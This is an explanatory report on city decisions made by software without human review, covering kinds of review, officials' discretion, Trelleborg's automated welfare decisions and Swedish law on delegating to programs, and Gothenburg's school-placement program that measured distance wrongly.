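# Automated City Decisions Without Human Review: Cases, Law and Ethics

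## What an automated city decision is and what counts as human review

An automated city decision is a ruling by a city authority about a particular person that takes effect before any official has judged that person's case. Software gathers the facts, applies a rule or a statistical model to them and sends out the result. City governments decide some welfare payments, school places, parking fines and permits this way. The practice predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. From 1986 the Dutch national agency for student grants used a computer to decide applications and print the letters, and an official assessed an application only if the student objected. Much of the argument about such systems concerns human review, which here means that an official checks the individual case. The check can range from spending an hour on the file to clicking a button.

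Rulings of this kind are administrative decisions. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025), a study of Danish public bodies, defines these as legally binding decisions on what is lawful in a specific case, for a specific person or firm. Examples include granting childcare benefit and refusing permission to build a house. A program that times traffic lights affects far more people, but it is outside the subject of this report because it makes no ruling on any of them. A chatbot on a city website is also outside the subject, although *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of government software in the Australian state of New South Wales, points out that bad advice from a chatbot can cause someone to lose an entitlement.

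### One decision from start to finish

In an invented case, Nora, a part-time cleaner, applies to her city for a heating allowance. Under the city's regulation, anyone with a monthly income below €1,500 qualifies. Nora normally earns €1,472, but last month her employer added €40 in late wages from the month before, raising her income to €1,512.

The chain starts with an application, as in Nora's case, or with detection, as when a roadside camera photographs a speeding car. Nora fills in a form on the city's website, where nobody asks to see her payslip, as a clerk at a counter might have done. The software then takes her address from the population register and last month's income from the tax register. An official involved at this point can notice things that a program misses. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on how to organise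 human checks, gives the example of a sum that looks like fraud only because of a misplaced comma. It also gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person lives at a protected address.

The program then checks Nora's income against the limit. Because €1,512 is not below €1,500, it records a refusal, which is the city's decision. The city sends her a letter or secure email that gives the reason and explains how to object. The stated reason, that her income exceeds the limit, is accurate but leaves out the late wages because the form had no box for them. If she sends in an objection, a formal request that the city reconsider, an official opens her file, possibly for the first time. If the city stands by its refusal, she can go to court, where a judge examines whether the city applied the law correctly.

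Some cities already use software to handle every step of a decision, from looking up data to sending the notice, without staff. Roehl and Crompvoets studied illness benefits in two Danish municipalities in 2019 and 2020, while both were still introducing a new system for about 40,000 decisions a year. The software compiled data from public databases and from what applicants had entered, made the decision, notified the people concerned and updated the records. It completed between 70 and 80 per cent of decisions without staff. Before the decision arrived, applicants got a simple receipt that didn't tell them what would happen next.

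### Rules, learned models and agents

The program that refused Nora is a rule-based system, which means that people wrote its conditions in the form "if X, then Y". The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the rules can trace why it refused her.

Developers build a learned model by giving a computer past cases, from which it works out the link between input and outcome. A model trained on old allowance files might give Nora a risk score of 0.7 because people with fluctuating wages more often had to pay money back. Such scores are used to rank people for investigation. Nobody wrote a rule about fluctuating wages, so the city would struggle to explain the link to her, and a reviewer who sees only the score has very little to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority considers meaningful human checks generally easy to organise for rule-based systems and harder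 for learned ones.

Many systems combine the two. A Danish national agency in Roehl and Crompvoets's study uses image recognition on satellite pictures to check what farmers are growing and a rule-based system for the subsidies.

A language-model agent is a newer kind of program, in which a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, reads documents, chooses the next step and operates other software. An agent could find the late wages on Nora's payslip and write to her employer to confirm them. It could also misread the payslip, or treat an identical one differently the next day. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) describes more modest uses in cities, such as chatbots for enquiries, document processing and data analysis, and presents generative AI as an aid to officials' judgement.

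Most of the fully automated city decisions documented so far come from rule-based systems, such as the Danish illness-benefit software. In New South Wales, Weatherall and colleagues approached all 128 local councils. Of the 35 that answered, 14 reported a total of 77 systems in use or on the way, and the most common type was "fully automated, rule-based system". Because the questionnaire offered that phrase as a single option, the answers can't be used to calculate what share of all automated decisions follow written rules. The range of tools is also widening. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from a research project on eight European countries, lists fixed decision trees, risk scores and large language models among the tools of welfare offices.

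### Four arrangements of review

A city has to decide when an official looks at a case, whatever software it uses. The most demanding arrangement is prior review of every case, where no decision takes effect until an official has judged it. Software can still do much of the work. One Danish municipality uses it to compile data and suggest the next step for people returning to work after a long illness, but officials handle every case and talk to the people concerned fairly often. Under this arrangement, an official reads Nora's file before the refusal goes out and may ask about the unusual month.

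With prior review of doubtful cases only, the software decides the plain cases and passes the rest to staff. In the illness-benefit system, officials get the cases that are complex or lack essential data, carry out the steps that the system suggests and return the cases to it. Whether an official sees a case therefore depends on what counts as doubtful. A human reader would consider Nora's case a close call, but the software treats it as plain because every field is full and one number is larger than the other. She gets an automatic refusal unless someone decided beforehand to send near misses, or all refusals, to an official.

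Nominal review is prior review in which the official lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called this "quasi-automation" and described a person looking at each case for three to five seconds, according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. The witness thought organisations do this to escape the rules for automated decisions. Under nominal review, Nora's refusal would appear in an official's long queue of cases with a "confirm" button beside it.

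It can be hard to tell from outside whether a human check is nominal. The debt-collection agency of New South Wales automated its garnishee orders, which take money straight from a debtor's bank account, and the number it issued rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Weatherall and colleagues recount that a senior barrister advised the state's ombudsman that the orders issued between early 2016 and March 2019 were unlawful because no authorised person had reasoned about them. The agency then added a person to the process, but doubts remained about whether that was enough.

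Under review on objection, someone checks the decision only if the person affected objects. Nora has to read the letter, work out that the late wages might matter and write back in time. How many people object varies, but in the Dutch system of automatic speeding fines, appeals were rare and the computer handled the overwhelming majority of cases alone.

Real systems often combine these arrangements. Roehl (2022), in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, distinguishes six types, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions, by how officials and software share the authority to decide. European data protection law has a narrower category, the decision "based solely on automated processing". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, argues that such legal definitions fit badly with the many systems that assist officials without replacing them.

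### Time, information and authority

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft contains a long list of questions about staff, screens, procedures and management. Three conditions largely determine whether a review is real or nominal.

A reviewer needs enough time to consider the decision. The Authority sets no minimum, because a reasonable amount of time depends on the decision, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers with too little.

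The reviewer also needs information, including facts that the program never had. An official who sees only "€1,512" and "limit €1,500" can only agree. If the official can also see the payslip or phone Nora, there is something to judge. Reviewers should also know roughly how the software reaches its results, or they would have to redo the entire assessment to check it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the Authority's final guidance, published on 23 July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

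The reviewer also needs authority to change the outcome, in practice as well as on paper. The draft describes a manager who gets an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the error. Officials who expect punishment for a wrong call will also tend to leave the software's answer alone. One test in the draft is to have officials decide several cases before they see the computer's results, then compare the two. Even a reviewer with all three may defer to the machine out of automation bias, the habit of trusting software too much.

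### Discretion at the counter, on the screen and in the code

A reviewer's power to help Nora depends on discretion, an official's legal freedom to weigh circumstances that the rule does not list. The classic account of discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as social workers, teachers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Lipsky argued that their daily choices add up to the policy people experience, whatever the legislature intended.

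He doubted that rules could remove this freedom. Many situations are too complicated to cover with rules written in advance, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Welfare regulations were also so extensive, and changed so often, that staff could consistently follow only the basic ones.

Staff could also resist a rule. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told employees to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Applicants who refused went to the bottom of the waiting list. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white applicants told them how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Some housing managers did not report their vacancies. The plan failed, and the staff's discretion, which had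 protected people from a rigid rule, had also preserved segregation.

In 1980, Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes two Dutch national operations, student grants and speeding fines, that had largely automated such decisions, and divides the change into three stages.

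At the street level, grant officials knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were. They estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Such an official could disregard Nora's late wages and grant her the allowance, or refuse it because she wore a good coat.

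The screen level developed gradually. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, first to store data and print letters, and each time the agency automated a step, it had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials were formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, a clear case of nominal review. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the forms and the computer decided. A clerk at this stage might know about Nora's late wages but have nowhere to enter them.

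At the system level the clerk disappears as well. Applicants enter their own data, the software draws the rest from tax and municipal registers, and the remaining staff build and connect systems, run them or answer questions and complaints. Bovens and Zouridis argued that at this stage discretion has passed to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn the law into code. For example, the regulation in Nora's case uses the term "monthly income" without explaining how to measure it. If the designer chooses last month's figure from the tax register, the system will refuse Nora and everyone else whose wages came late. A three-month average would put her income at €1,472, and she would get the money. Something similar happened with Dutch student grants, where designers built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the system and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

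The Netherlands also automated speeding fines, but in a single step. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. The country then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, cameras took over most of the detection, and a central agency sent out fixed fines with no human intervention. Under the new law, a missing sign was no longer a reason to reduce the fine.

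Bovens and Zouridis saw an advantage in the system level because a computer is not influenced by seeing who came by car. They cited research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors arose where the support was partial and officials relied on it too heavily, so the screen level may be the worst of the three. The drawback of the system level is "digital rigidity", their term for treatment that is arbitrary because it ignores the circumstances of the case. As a partial remedy, they proposed hardship clauses, which let people raise facts that the algorithm does not consider, and a guarantee that a staff member will assess an individual situation on request. They also wanted the decision trees published online.

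Bovens and Zouridis's account covers only agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws written as if/then rules, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. A law that lists interests for an official to weigh is much harder to program. Roehl and Crompvoets call the Danish bodies they studied "imperfect examples" of the system level, and officials there still handle a substantial minority of cases. Goldsmith and Yang, in a mainly conceptual paper, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution, which is close to what Bovens and Zouridis found with much simpler software.

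It is less clear whether anyone supervises discretion once it has moved. The Danish managers formally responsible for automated decisions tended to believe that the IT department was responsible. One head of department in the illness-benefit case told Roehl and Crompvoets that it was difficult to assess the quality of decisions the software made alone, and asked whether doing so was actually required.

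## Trelleborg: welfare applications decided by software

Trelleborg is an industrial town of about 45,000 people at the southern tip of Sweden. In early 2017 it became the first Swedish municipality to let software decide applications for social assistance, the payment that covers food, rent and other basic costs for people with no other adequate income. Municipalities run this benefit under the national Social Services Act. Part of the payment follows a national standard. The rest covers reasonable personal expenses, so someone has to judge what is reasonable. Applicants must also do what they can to support themselves, which usually means looking for work.

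Trelleborg introduced the software late in a longer reorganisation. By 2015 it had moved social assistance from its social services office to its Labour Market Agency and opened an online application form. In 2016 it began automating simpler tasks, such as calculating fees for home care, and in 2017 it added the program for social assistance, which staff nicknamed Ernst. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how the program worked, based on eleven interviews with local politicians, managers and caseworkers between 2017 and 2019, but none with applicants.

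Ernst was a rule-based system that used robotic process automation, software that operates other programs as a clerk would, by logging in, copying figures and pasting them elsewhere. To build it, the municipality filmed a caseworker at work and had those steps programmed.

### From the form to the decision

First-time applicants in Trelleborg meet a caseworker in person. Those who still need help must reapply every month, and the software was built mainly for these repeat applications.

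The applicant logs in with an electronic ID and enters the members of the household, their income, and expenses such as rent, medicine and childcare. Instructions are available in Swedish, English and Arabic, but answers must be in Swedish. A help desk at City Hall assists people who get stuck. At first, staff checked about every tenth application and asked only those applicants for proof of income and expenses. In May 2019, after discussing items such as a rent contract, Trelleborg began to require some documentation with new applications.

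The online form also offers a meeting, as early as the next day, with a caseworker who specialises in employment. This meeting requires more judgement than any other step. The caseworker checks whether the applicant has registered as unemployed, applied for jobs and written a CV, and the two of them draw up an activity plan.

The software then logs into the municipality's case system, copies in the applicant's answers and checks them against official registers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020), the software uses a database of information from seven agencies, including tax records and student loans. It compares the household's figures with the previous month's and checks that the applicant has a current activity plan or, if unable to work, a certificate. It calculates what the household is entitled to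 and records a full grant, a partial grant or a refusal. The applicant gets a text message and an email, and logs in to read the decision.

If the household's situation has changed significantly since the previous month, the program passes the application to a caseworker. AlgorithmWatch reported that the software decided about one in three repeat applications. According to municipal reports that Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen cite, the software did some of the work on 85 per cent of online applications and handled 30 per cent from start to finish. Caseworkers therefore still decided most cases, often with figures the software had prepared.

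Refusals were harder to automate than approvals. A manager explained in October 2018 that there are many possible reasons for a refusal and that the municipality has to justify the one it gives. Trelleborg added automatic refusals in June 2019. Anyone refused can appeal, and a caseworker then reviews the case. Help-desk staff print the decision and explain how to appeal, but they don't write the appeal because they don't want to be held responsible if it fails.

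Under this system, caseworkers review only doubtful cases before a decision, and a change in circumstances is the main sign of doubt. This test is more sensible than the one that failed Nora, the invented applicant whose late wages pushed her just over the limit. Her income had risen since the previous month, so a program like Trelleborg's might have sent her case to a caseworker, depending on how large a change counted as significant. The test is less likely to catch mistakes that are already in the file. If the caseworker at the first meeting never learned that a child in the household had special needs, the figures could stay the same every month and not trigger a review.

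The municipality denied that it had fully automated anything. Its project leader regarded the software as decision support. She said in 2018 that an official decides the main question in social assistance, whether the applicant is available for work, and that every case has a named official who is formally accountable. But when the software alone handles a later application, no official has judged that application, even if one met the applicant months earlier, so the decision is automated in the sense used here. The caseworkers seem to have seen it that way too, since Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that they felt relieved of some of their responsibility for decisions.

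### Staff, speed and the number of recipients

Accounts of Trelleborg often mention that the number of caseworkers handling applications fell from eleven to three. Eticas Foundation, for example, repeats the figure and credits it to a 2019 AlgorithmWatch report. But the municipality had also moved staff from processing applications to helping people find work, so the drop is not a measure of jobs lost to the software or money saved on salaries.

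OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation*, which presents the municipality's own case for its project, states that every online applicant in 2016 got a decision within one business day. The wait had previously been ten days. But the software was not yet deciding social assistance in 2016, so this improvement came from the online form and the reorganisation. The municipality told AlgorithmWatch that the software later cut the time for some decisions from two days to less than a minute. The earlier improvement probably mattered much more to someone who couldn't pay the rent.

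The municipality also reported that 450 people left social assistance in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier. These totals include anyone who stopped receiving assistance, whether they found a job, moved away, were wrongly refused or gave up on the online form. Supporters of the Trelleborg model have cited such numbers as a success, but the totals would also rise if the software were turning away people in need. The software also ran for only part of the five years, alongside a large programme to get people into work, and the municipality credited both the programme and the automation.

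To check whether the software decided correctly, experienced caseworkers would have to judge a sample of the same applications without seeing its decisions, and someone would then have to compare the two sets of decisions. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did not test whether the decisions were fair, uniform and lawful, which they considered beyond the scope of their study.

### The case for the software and the social workers' objections

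Trelleborg's managers argued that people in financial trouble need a quick answer, that a program treats everyone by the same rules, and that staff should spend their time helping people instead of copying figures. Some caseworkers agreed. One told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that it was easier to concentrate on the law without facing applicants who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. A local politician also defended the decision to stop demanding receipts, saying that most people want to do their best.

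Other social workers objected strongly. When Kungsbacka, a town about 300 kilometres further north, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers resigned, and most never came back. A local union representative told AlgorithmWatch that they doubted the automation was legal. They also objected to moving social assistance to the employment department, because staff who concentrate on getting a parent into work may miss that a child is in trouble. This second objection is to the reorganisation and would apply even if officials made every decision by hand. Kungsbacka had not fully automated its decisions by early 2020. That January, the national inspectorate for health and social care, IVO (2020), criticised the town for restricting how people could apply for assistance.

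The claim about equal treatment also drew criticism. Svensson (2019), in *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), studied assistance software in a collaboration between Lund University and Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union representing social workers. She told AlgorithmWatch that municipalities were naive to assume a robot is impartial, since they had modelled their programs on what social workers already did, including any prejudices. Trelleborg had built its program from film of a caseworker, so the program could have applied that person's habits to every applicant. Svensson also thought that turning the law into code changes the benefit itself, because the law had originally required an individual assessment. By her account, though, social assistance had been moving towards general rules for 20 years before the software.

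Many social workers shared these doubts. *Socialarbetare om automatisering i socialt arbete* (Scaramuzzino, 2019) reports a survey of a random sample of the same union's members in autumn 2018. Many doubted that automation would free up time, and most thought that software cannot make individual assessments. Few municipalities used such software then, so the survey is better evidence of social workers' fears than of the software's actual effects.

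Later research partly supports the doubts about time savings. For *Digital automatisering i kommunal socialtjänst*, Svensson (2023) interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers in five municipalities in 2020 and again in 2022. The municipalities had hoped to become more efficient, but she doubted that they had, because the new technology took up so many resources.

How any saved time is used depends on managers' priorities. In one small municipality in 2021, each caseworker handled 150 to 170 households, while a caseworker elsewhere might have had 30. Its caseworkers no longer met applicants and left that to job coaches. Another municipality of similar size wanted its caseworkers to spend 30 per cent of their time with clients. They got more time for this, but they attributed it to the decision to stop routinely collecting documents, and one said that the robot had made no difference.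 Some also complained about having to see every client once a month, even when there was nothing to discuss.

*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on approvals. The researchers examined 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the software was introduced and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, especially on requests for expenses outside the national standard, but the researchers found no significant link between the use of the software and the outcome of a case. Both can be true because a municipality may introduce stricter policies at the same time as the software, or start receiving different kinds of requests. All four municipalities adopted the software, so the study has no comparison group. The software also supported social workers, who remained essential for individual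 assessments, so the study can't show how a program performs when it decides alone.

The drop in generosity is also relevant to Trelleborg's figures, because a municipality that refuses more requests will tend to have fewer people on assistance even if nobody has found a job.

### Two attempts to find out how the program decided

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist at Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its program reached decisions. The municipality showed him a short film, and he then asked for pictures of the screens caseworkers used. In September 2019, still without a satisfactory answer, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who supervise Swedish public authorities and can criticise but not penalise them.

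The union argued that people have a democratic right to meaningful information about automated decisions, in a form they can understand without knowing how to program. After the complaint, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart, but he said he still didn't know what would lead to a refusal. Trelleborg maintained that it had supplied everything he asked for. The Ombudsmen had not ruled by autumn 2020, so the complaint had not yet settled how much a municipality has to explain.

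The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code under Sweden's law on public access to official documents. Trelleborg refused, claiming the code was a trade secret. Ramel appealed, and in February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that the code was an official document because a Danish company had written the software specially for Trelleborg, the municipality now owned it, and releasing it would not harm any individual.

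The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently out of use. AlgorithmWatch sketched a rough decision tree but could not establish with certainty how the rules worked, because the program depended on data and other software that Trelleborg had not released. The municipality had also handed over the code without removing the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the welfare services.

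Ramel won his case, but Vinge said that having the code changed nothing for the union. A refused applicant needs to know which fact led to the refusal and whether that fact was correct, which is hard to learn from 136,000 lines of rules. Neither dispute was about whether an official should review each application. Even if Trelleborg published a perfect explanation of its program, individual cases could still go unchecked.

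### Can a committee delegate to a program?

A more basic legal question was whether Trelleborg could delegate these decisions to software at all. In a Swedish municipality, committees of politicians hold the power to make them. The Local Government Act allowed a committee to delegate that power to some of its members or to an employee, and a program is neither. Trelleborg and its lawyers considered the arrangement lawful, but according to AlgorithmWatch, everyone else who had assessed the question disagreed. State agencies did not have this problem, because a law had expressly allowed them to automate decisions since 2018. Trelleborg therefore had a good reason to describe its software as decision support, since a program that only assists an official needs no delegated power.

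Parliament changed the law in 2022. The government's bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022), proposed that committees could also delegate decisions to an "automated decision function", in single cases or groups of cases. The committee remains responsible for the decisions, just as it does when an employee makes them. It has to check beforehand that automation is lawful for that type of case, monitor how the system works, and keep staff who can take over cases the system can't process. The amendment, *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2022), took effect on 1 July 2022, more than five years after Trelleborg's software started deciding applications. The national association of municipalities and regions informed its members of the new right in a circular, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner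 och regioner* (SKR, 2022).

The amendment has four exceptions, on top of the existing ban on delegating matters of principle or major importance:

- decisions that people can challenge only through "legality review", in which a court may cancel an unlawful decision but not replace it with a better one
- decisions that nobody can appeal, such as those on residents' parking
- public procurement
- systems that let people choose between approved providers of a service. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023) added authorisation systems to this exception from 1 January 2024.

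The government's main reason for the exceptions was that European data protection law requires safeguards around automated decisions. Sweden's general law on administrative procedure provides them by letting people see their file, respond to information about them, have errors corrected and appeal. The government therefore wanted automation only where the Swedish law applies in full.

Social assistance does not fall under any of the four exceptions, because applicants can appeal in the ordinary way, but the amendment doesn't settle whether a program may decide it. According to the bill, other laws can indirectly require a human, for instance through rules on how an official investigates a case, and social services is one area where this happens. It describes automation as most suitable where clear rules determine the answer and the decision rests entirely on information from the applicant.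 A routine monthly renewal of the standard amount fits that description fairly well, but a request for an unusual expense fits it much less, because someone has to judge whether the expense is reasonable. The government left the exact boundary to be worked out in practice and rejected the union's proposal for a list of unsuitable uses.

Most of the organisations the government consulted supported the change or had no objection. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen supported it but expected that it would be hard to decide which cases were suitable for automation. Akademikerförbundet SSR opposed it, arguing that municipalities first needed a way to explain the logic of their programs to ordinary people. Centrum för rättvisa, a legal organisation, wanted the law to require municipalities to tell people when a decision was automated and to reconsider it on request. The government considered the ordinary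 rules on correcting decisions sufficient, so the amendment contains no special right to have a human reconsider the case.

Other municipalities began preparing to use the new power for simpler decisions than those on welfare. The municipality of Sundsvall wrote internal guidelines and planned to automate decisions on pupils' travel to school (Sundsvalls kommun, 2022). The government's bill had given distance as an example of a fact a program could check, but Gothenburg had by then assigned school places with a program that measured distance the wrong way.

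## Gothenburg: school places assigned by a program with the wrong distance rule

In the spring of 2020, the school authority in Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used a program for the first time to assign places to about 12,000 children who would start at a new school that autumn. The program measured the straight-line distance between home and school, although the rules required the distance on foot or by bicycle. Because a wide river divides the city, hundreds of children got places on the opposite side, some of them an hour's journey from home.

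The fullest account is by Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital technology at the University of Gothenburg, in her chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). She had a personal stake in the case, since the program wrongly placed her son and she sued the city. But the city's auditors later confirmed her main claims about how the program worked.

### The rules and the program

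Under the Swedish Education Act, a child gets a place at the school the parents choose unless that would deprive another child of a place at a school near home. If a city uses distance to decide who has priority, the courts expect it to use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg had also set maximum distances, measured along the route to school. *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020) lists them as about two kilometres up to year 3, four kilometres in years 4 to 6 and eight kilometres in years 7 to 9.

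Officials had previously worked out the placements in spreadsheets. The new program, a simple rule-based system, produced all of them at once from the number of free places, the addresses of children and schools, and the parents' wishes. It measured distance wrongly, gave too little weight to what parents wanted, and had the wrong addresses for some schools.

Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the authority that straight-line distances would give strange results. The authority went ahead and made only a few spot checks before it released the placements. Its own procedures required staff to refer any placement that went against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but staff didn't do this, and the person who formally made the decisions never saw them. According to the auditors, the authority skipped a fuller check because it worried that staff might be tempted to change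 individual placements.

Like Trelleborg, the city later described its program as a support tool for officials, but no official had judged the individual cases first.

### One wrong placement, three children

Three invented children show how the distance error spread. Alva, who is about to start year 7, lives on the south bank. North School is across the river, 1.5 km away in a straight line but 7 km by the bridge. South School, on her own side, is 1.8 km away in a straight line and 2 km on foot.

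Suppose the program first tries to place each child at the school nearest in a straight line and, when a school has too few places, favours the children who live closest by the same measure. Since 1.5 is less than 1.8, the program sends Alva across the river, where she takes the last place at North School.

Bilal lives on the north bank, 1.9 km from North School on foot and 1.7 km in a straight line. Ranked by walking distance, he would have been well ahead of Alva for that place. The program instead compares his straight-line distance with Alva's 1.5 km and assigns him to Hill School, a 2.5 km walk away. He takes the last place there, which would otherwise have gone to Clara, who lives 3 km from Hill School. She is assigned to a fourth school, 6 km from home.

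| Child | School by walking distance | School assigned by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Alva | South School, 2 km | North School, 7 km |
| Bilal | North School, 1.9 km | Hill School, 2.5 km |
| Clara | Hill School, 3 km | Fourth school, 6 km |
| Total distance on foot | 6.9 km | 15.5 km |

Bilal lives closer to Hill School than Clara by any measure, so the program ranked the two of them correctly, and the river did not affect their order. Clara lost her place only because Bilal took it, and he should never have needed it. All three journeys are within the eight-kilometre limit, so a search for children beyond the limit would miss them all.

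### How many children were in the wrong school?

*AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2022), a summary of a seminar by Kronblad, puts the number of misplaced children at over 1,000. This includes every child the program sent to a different school than a lawfully coded program would have, so Alva, Bilal and Clara would all be counted.

In a 2025 article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank in Brussels, Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to spend all their lower secondary years at the wrong school. This figure excludes younger children and those who later got a better place, so it is compatible with the higher number. Kronblad's chapter also refers once to "thousands" of misplaced children, without a count to support it.

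Any exact total would depend on which lawful set of placements is used for comparison. Many different sets could have been lawful, and a child might get a place at a particular school in one but not in another.

According to the city's statistics, 13 per cent of the children whose parents stated a preference (roughly 1,400 children) got none of the schools their parents had listed, compared with 4 per cent the year before. The city warned that the two years were hard to compare because parents could now list five schools instead of three, but a longer list should have made it easier to get one of them. The wrong distance rule can't explain all 1,400 cases, since some popular schools would have been full under any rule.

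### What the city put right

The authority published the placements at four in the afternoon on 30 April 2020, just before a long weekend. Parents began phoning one another that evening. The program had split Kronblad's son's class across eight schools, and four children from the same block had places at four different schools. About a hundred children from Majorna, a district near the centre, got school places on Lindholmen, across the river, which meant taking a tram, a bus and a boat. Each letter showed only one child's placement, so families saw the pattern only when they compared letters.

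Kronblad recalls in *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (The Guardian, 2026) that the authority calmly told parents they could appeal. About 875 had appealed by 20 May. By then the city had apologised and begun looking for children whose schools were too far away, including those whose parents had not appealed. That spring it sent out about 500 new decisions, which it offered as a choice, and promised that no other child would lose a place they wanted to keep.

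This correction was fairly generous to the children it covered, but they were mainly those beyond the distance limits. Everyone else could apply to change schools, as any family could. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports the results from early July. Of about 2,100 applications, some unrelated to the spring placements, about 500 led to an offer and 1,600 to a refusal, many because the schools were full.

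In August the director of the school authority apologised again and presented an action plan that included new placement rules that would follow the Education Act more clearly, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020). The city auditors published their findings on 17 March 2021, almost a year after the placements. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) reports that they gave the politicians on the schools committee the most serious grade of criticism but recommended discharging them from liability.

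The next round went much better. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that only 5 per cent of those who had stated a preference got none of their listed schools. But there were fewer children to place, the city had created more places in crowded areas, and the rules had changed. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) describes a new limit of six kilometres for years 7 to 9, which would have ruled out Alva's trip over the bridge. Priority would now go to the child who faced the longest journey to another school if refused. Because so much changed at once, the improvement doesn't show how much harm the straight-line rule alone had done.

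### Why individual appeals could not undo the error

In Sweden, a national appeals board for education reviews school placements after a city has made them. This works when the mistake is in the appellant's own case, such as a wrong home address, but it works badly when one child's place depends on where the program has put the other children.

If Clara appeals, the board will find that Hill School is full and that Bilal lives closer to it. On those facts the refusal is right, but the mistake is in the placement of Alva, whom Clara has never heard of.

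Bilal has a stronger case, because a map would show that Alva lives across the river. But Alva already has the place, so to let Bilal in, the city must either fit an extra pupil into North School or move a child who may not have complained. If Alva appeals and wins, her place becomes free, but Bilal gets it only if he is still asking for it, and Clara benefits only if he then leaves Hill School.

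To fix the error fully, the city would have had to correct the program and assign all the places again. Redoing the calculation would not have been difficult. In comments to the government that November, Göteborgs Stad (2020) said it had re-run the placements that spring as circumstances changed, with five major re-runs and countless smaller ones. But once families had their letters, a complete re-run would have taken places away from children who were happy with them. A check before 30 April would have avoided that conflict.

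Individual appeals also favour children whose parents have the time, knowledge and determination to use them. Kronblad wanted a remedy for the other children too, so she challenged the program itself.

### The case against the code

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Administrative Court in Gothenburg to review the legality of the code and of the way the city had used it. She wasn't trying to change her son's placement. She argued that if the court found the code unlawful, all the placements would be invalid and the city would have to redo them.

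She claimed that the city had fully automated the decisions, which municipalities could not lawfully do before the legal change that followed Trelleborg's welfare software. She also claimed that the program used straight-line distance and neglected parents' wishes, and that its errors in placing some children had caused errors in placing others. As evidence, she submitted an analysis of the actual placements, from which she had inferred how the program worked.

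She had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails and received neither the code nor a formal refusal. This left her worse off than the journalist who obtained Trelleborg's source code, because he had a refusal to appeal.

The city replied that officials had made the decisions with the program's support and had done their best to follow parents' wishes, but it submitted no evidence for this. The outcome therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof, since that side would lose if it couldn't prove the disputed facts. The court placed the burden on Kronblad, who had to disprove the city's account and show that software, not authorised officials, had made the decisions. Her analysis of the results was not enough, and the court did not ask the city for the code.

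Kronblad thinks the court had two ways to avoid this outcome. Swedish administrative courts have a duty to investigate, so the judges could have ordered the city to produce whatever they needed. They could also have shifted the burden of proof to the city, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side has access to the evidence. She cites a 2024 ruling in which the Supreme Administrative Court expected a municipality to account for the information behind its decision, but it came too late to guide the judges in Gothenburg.

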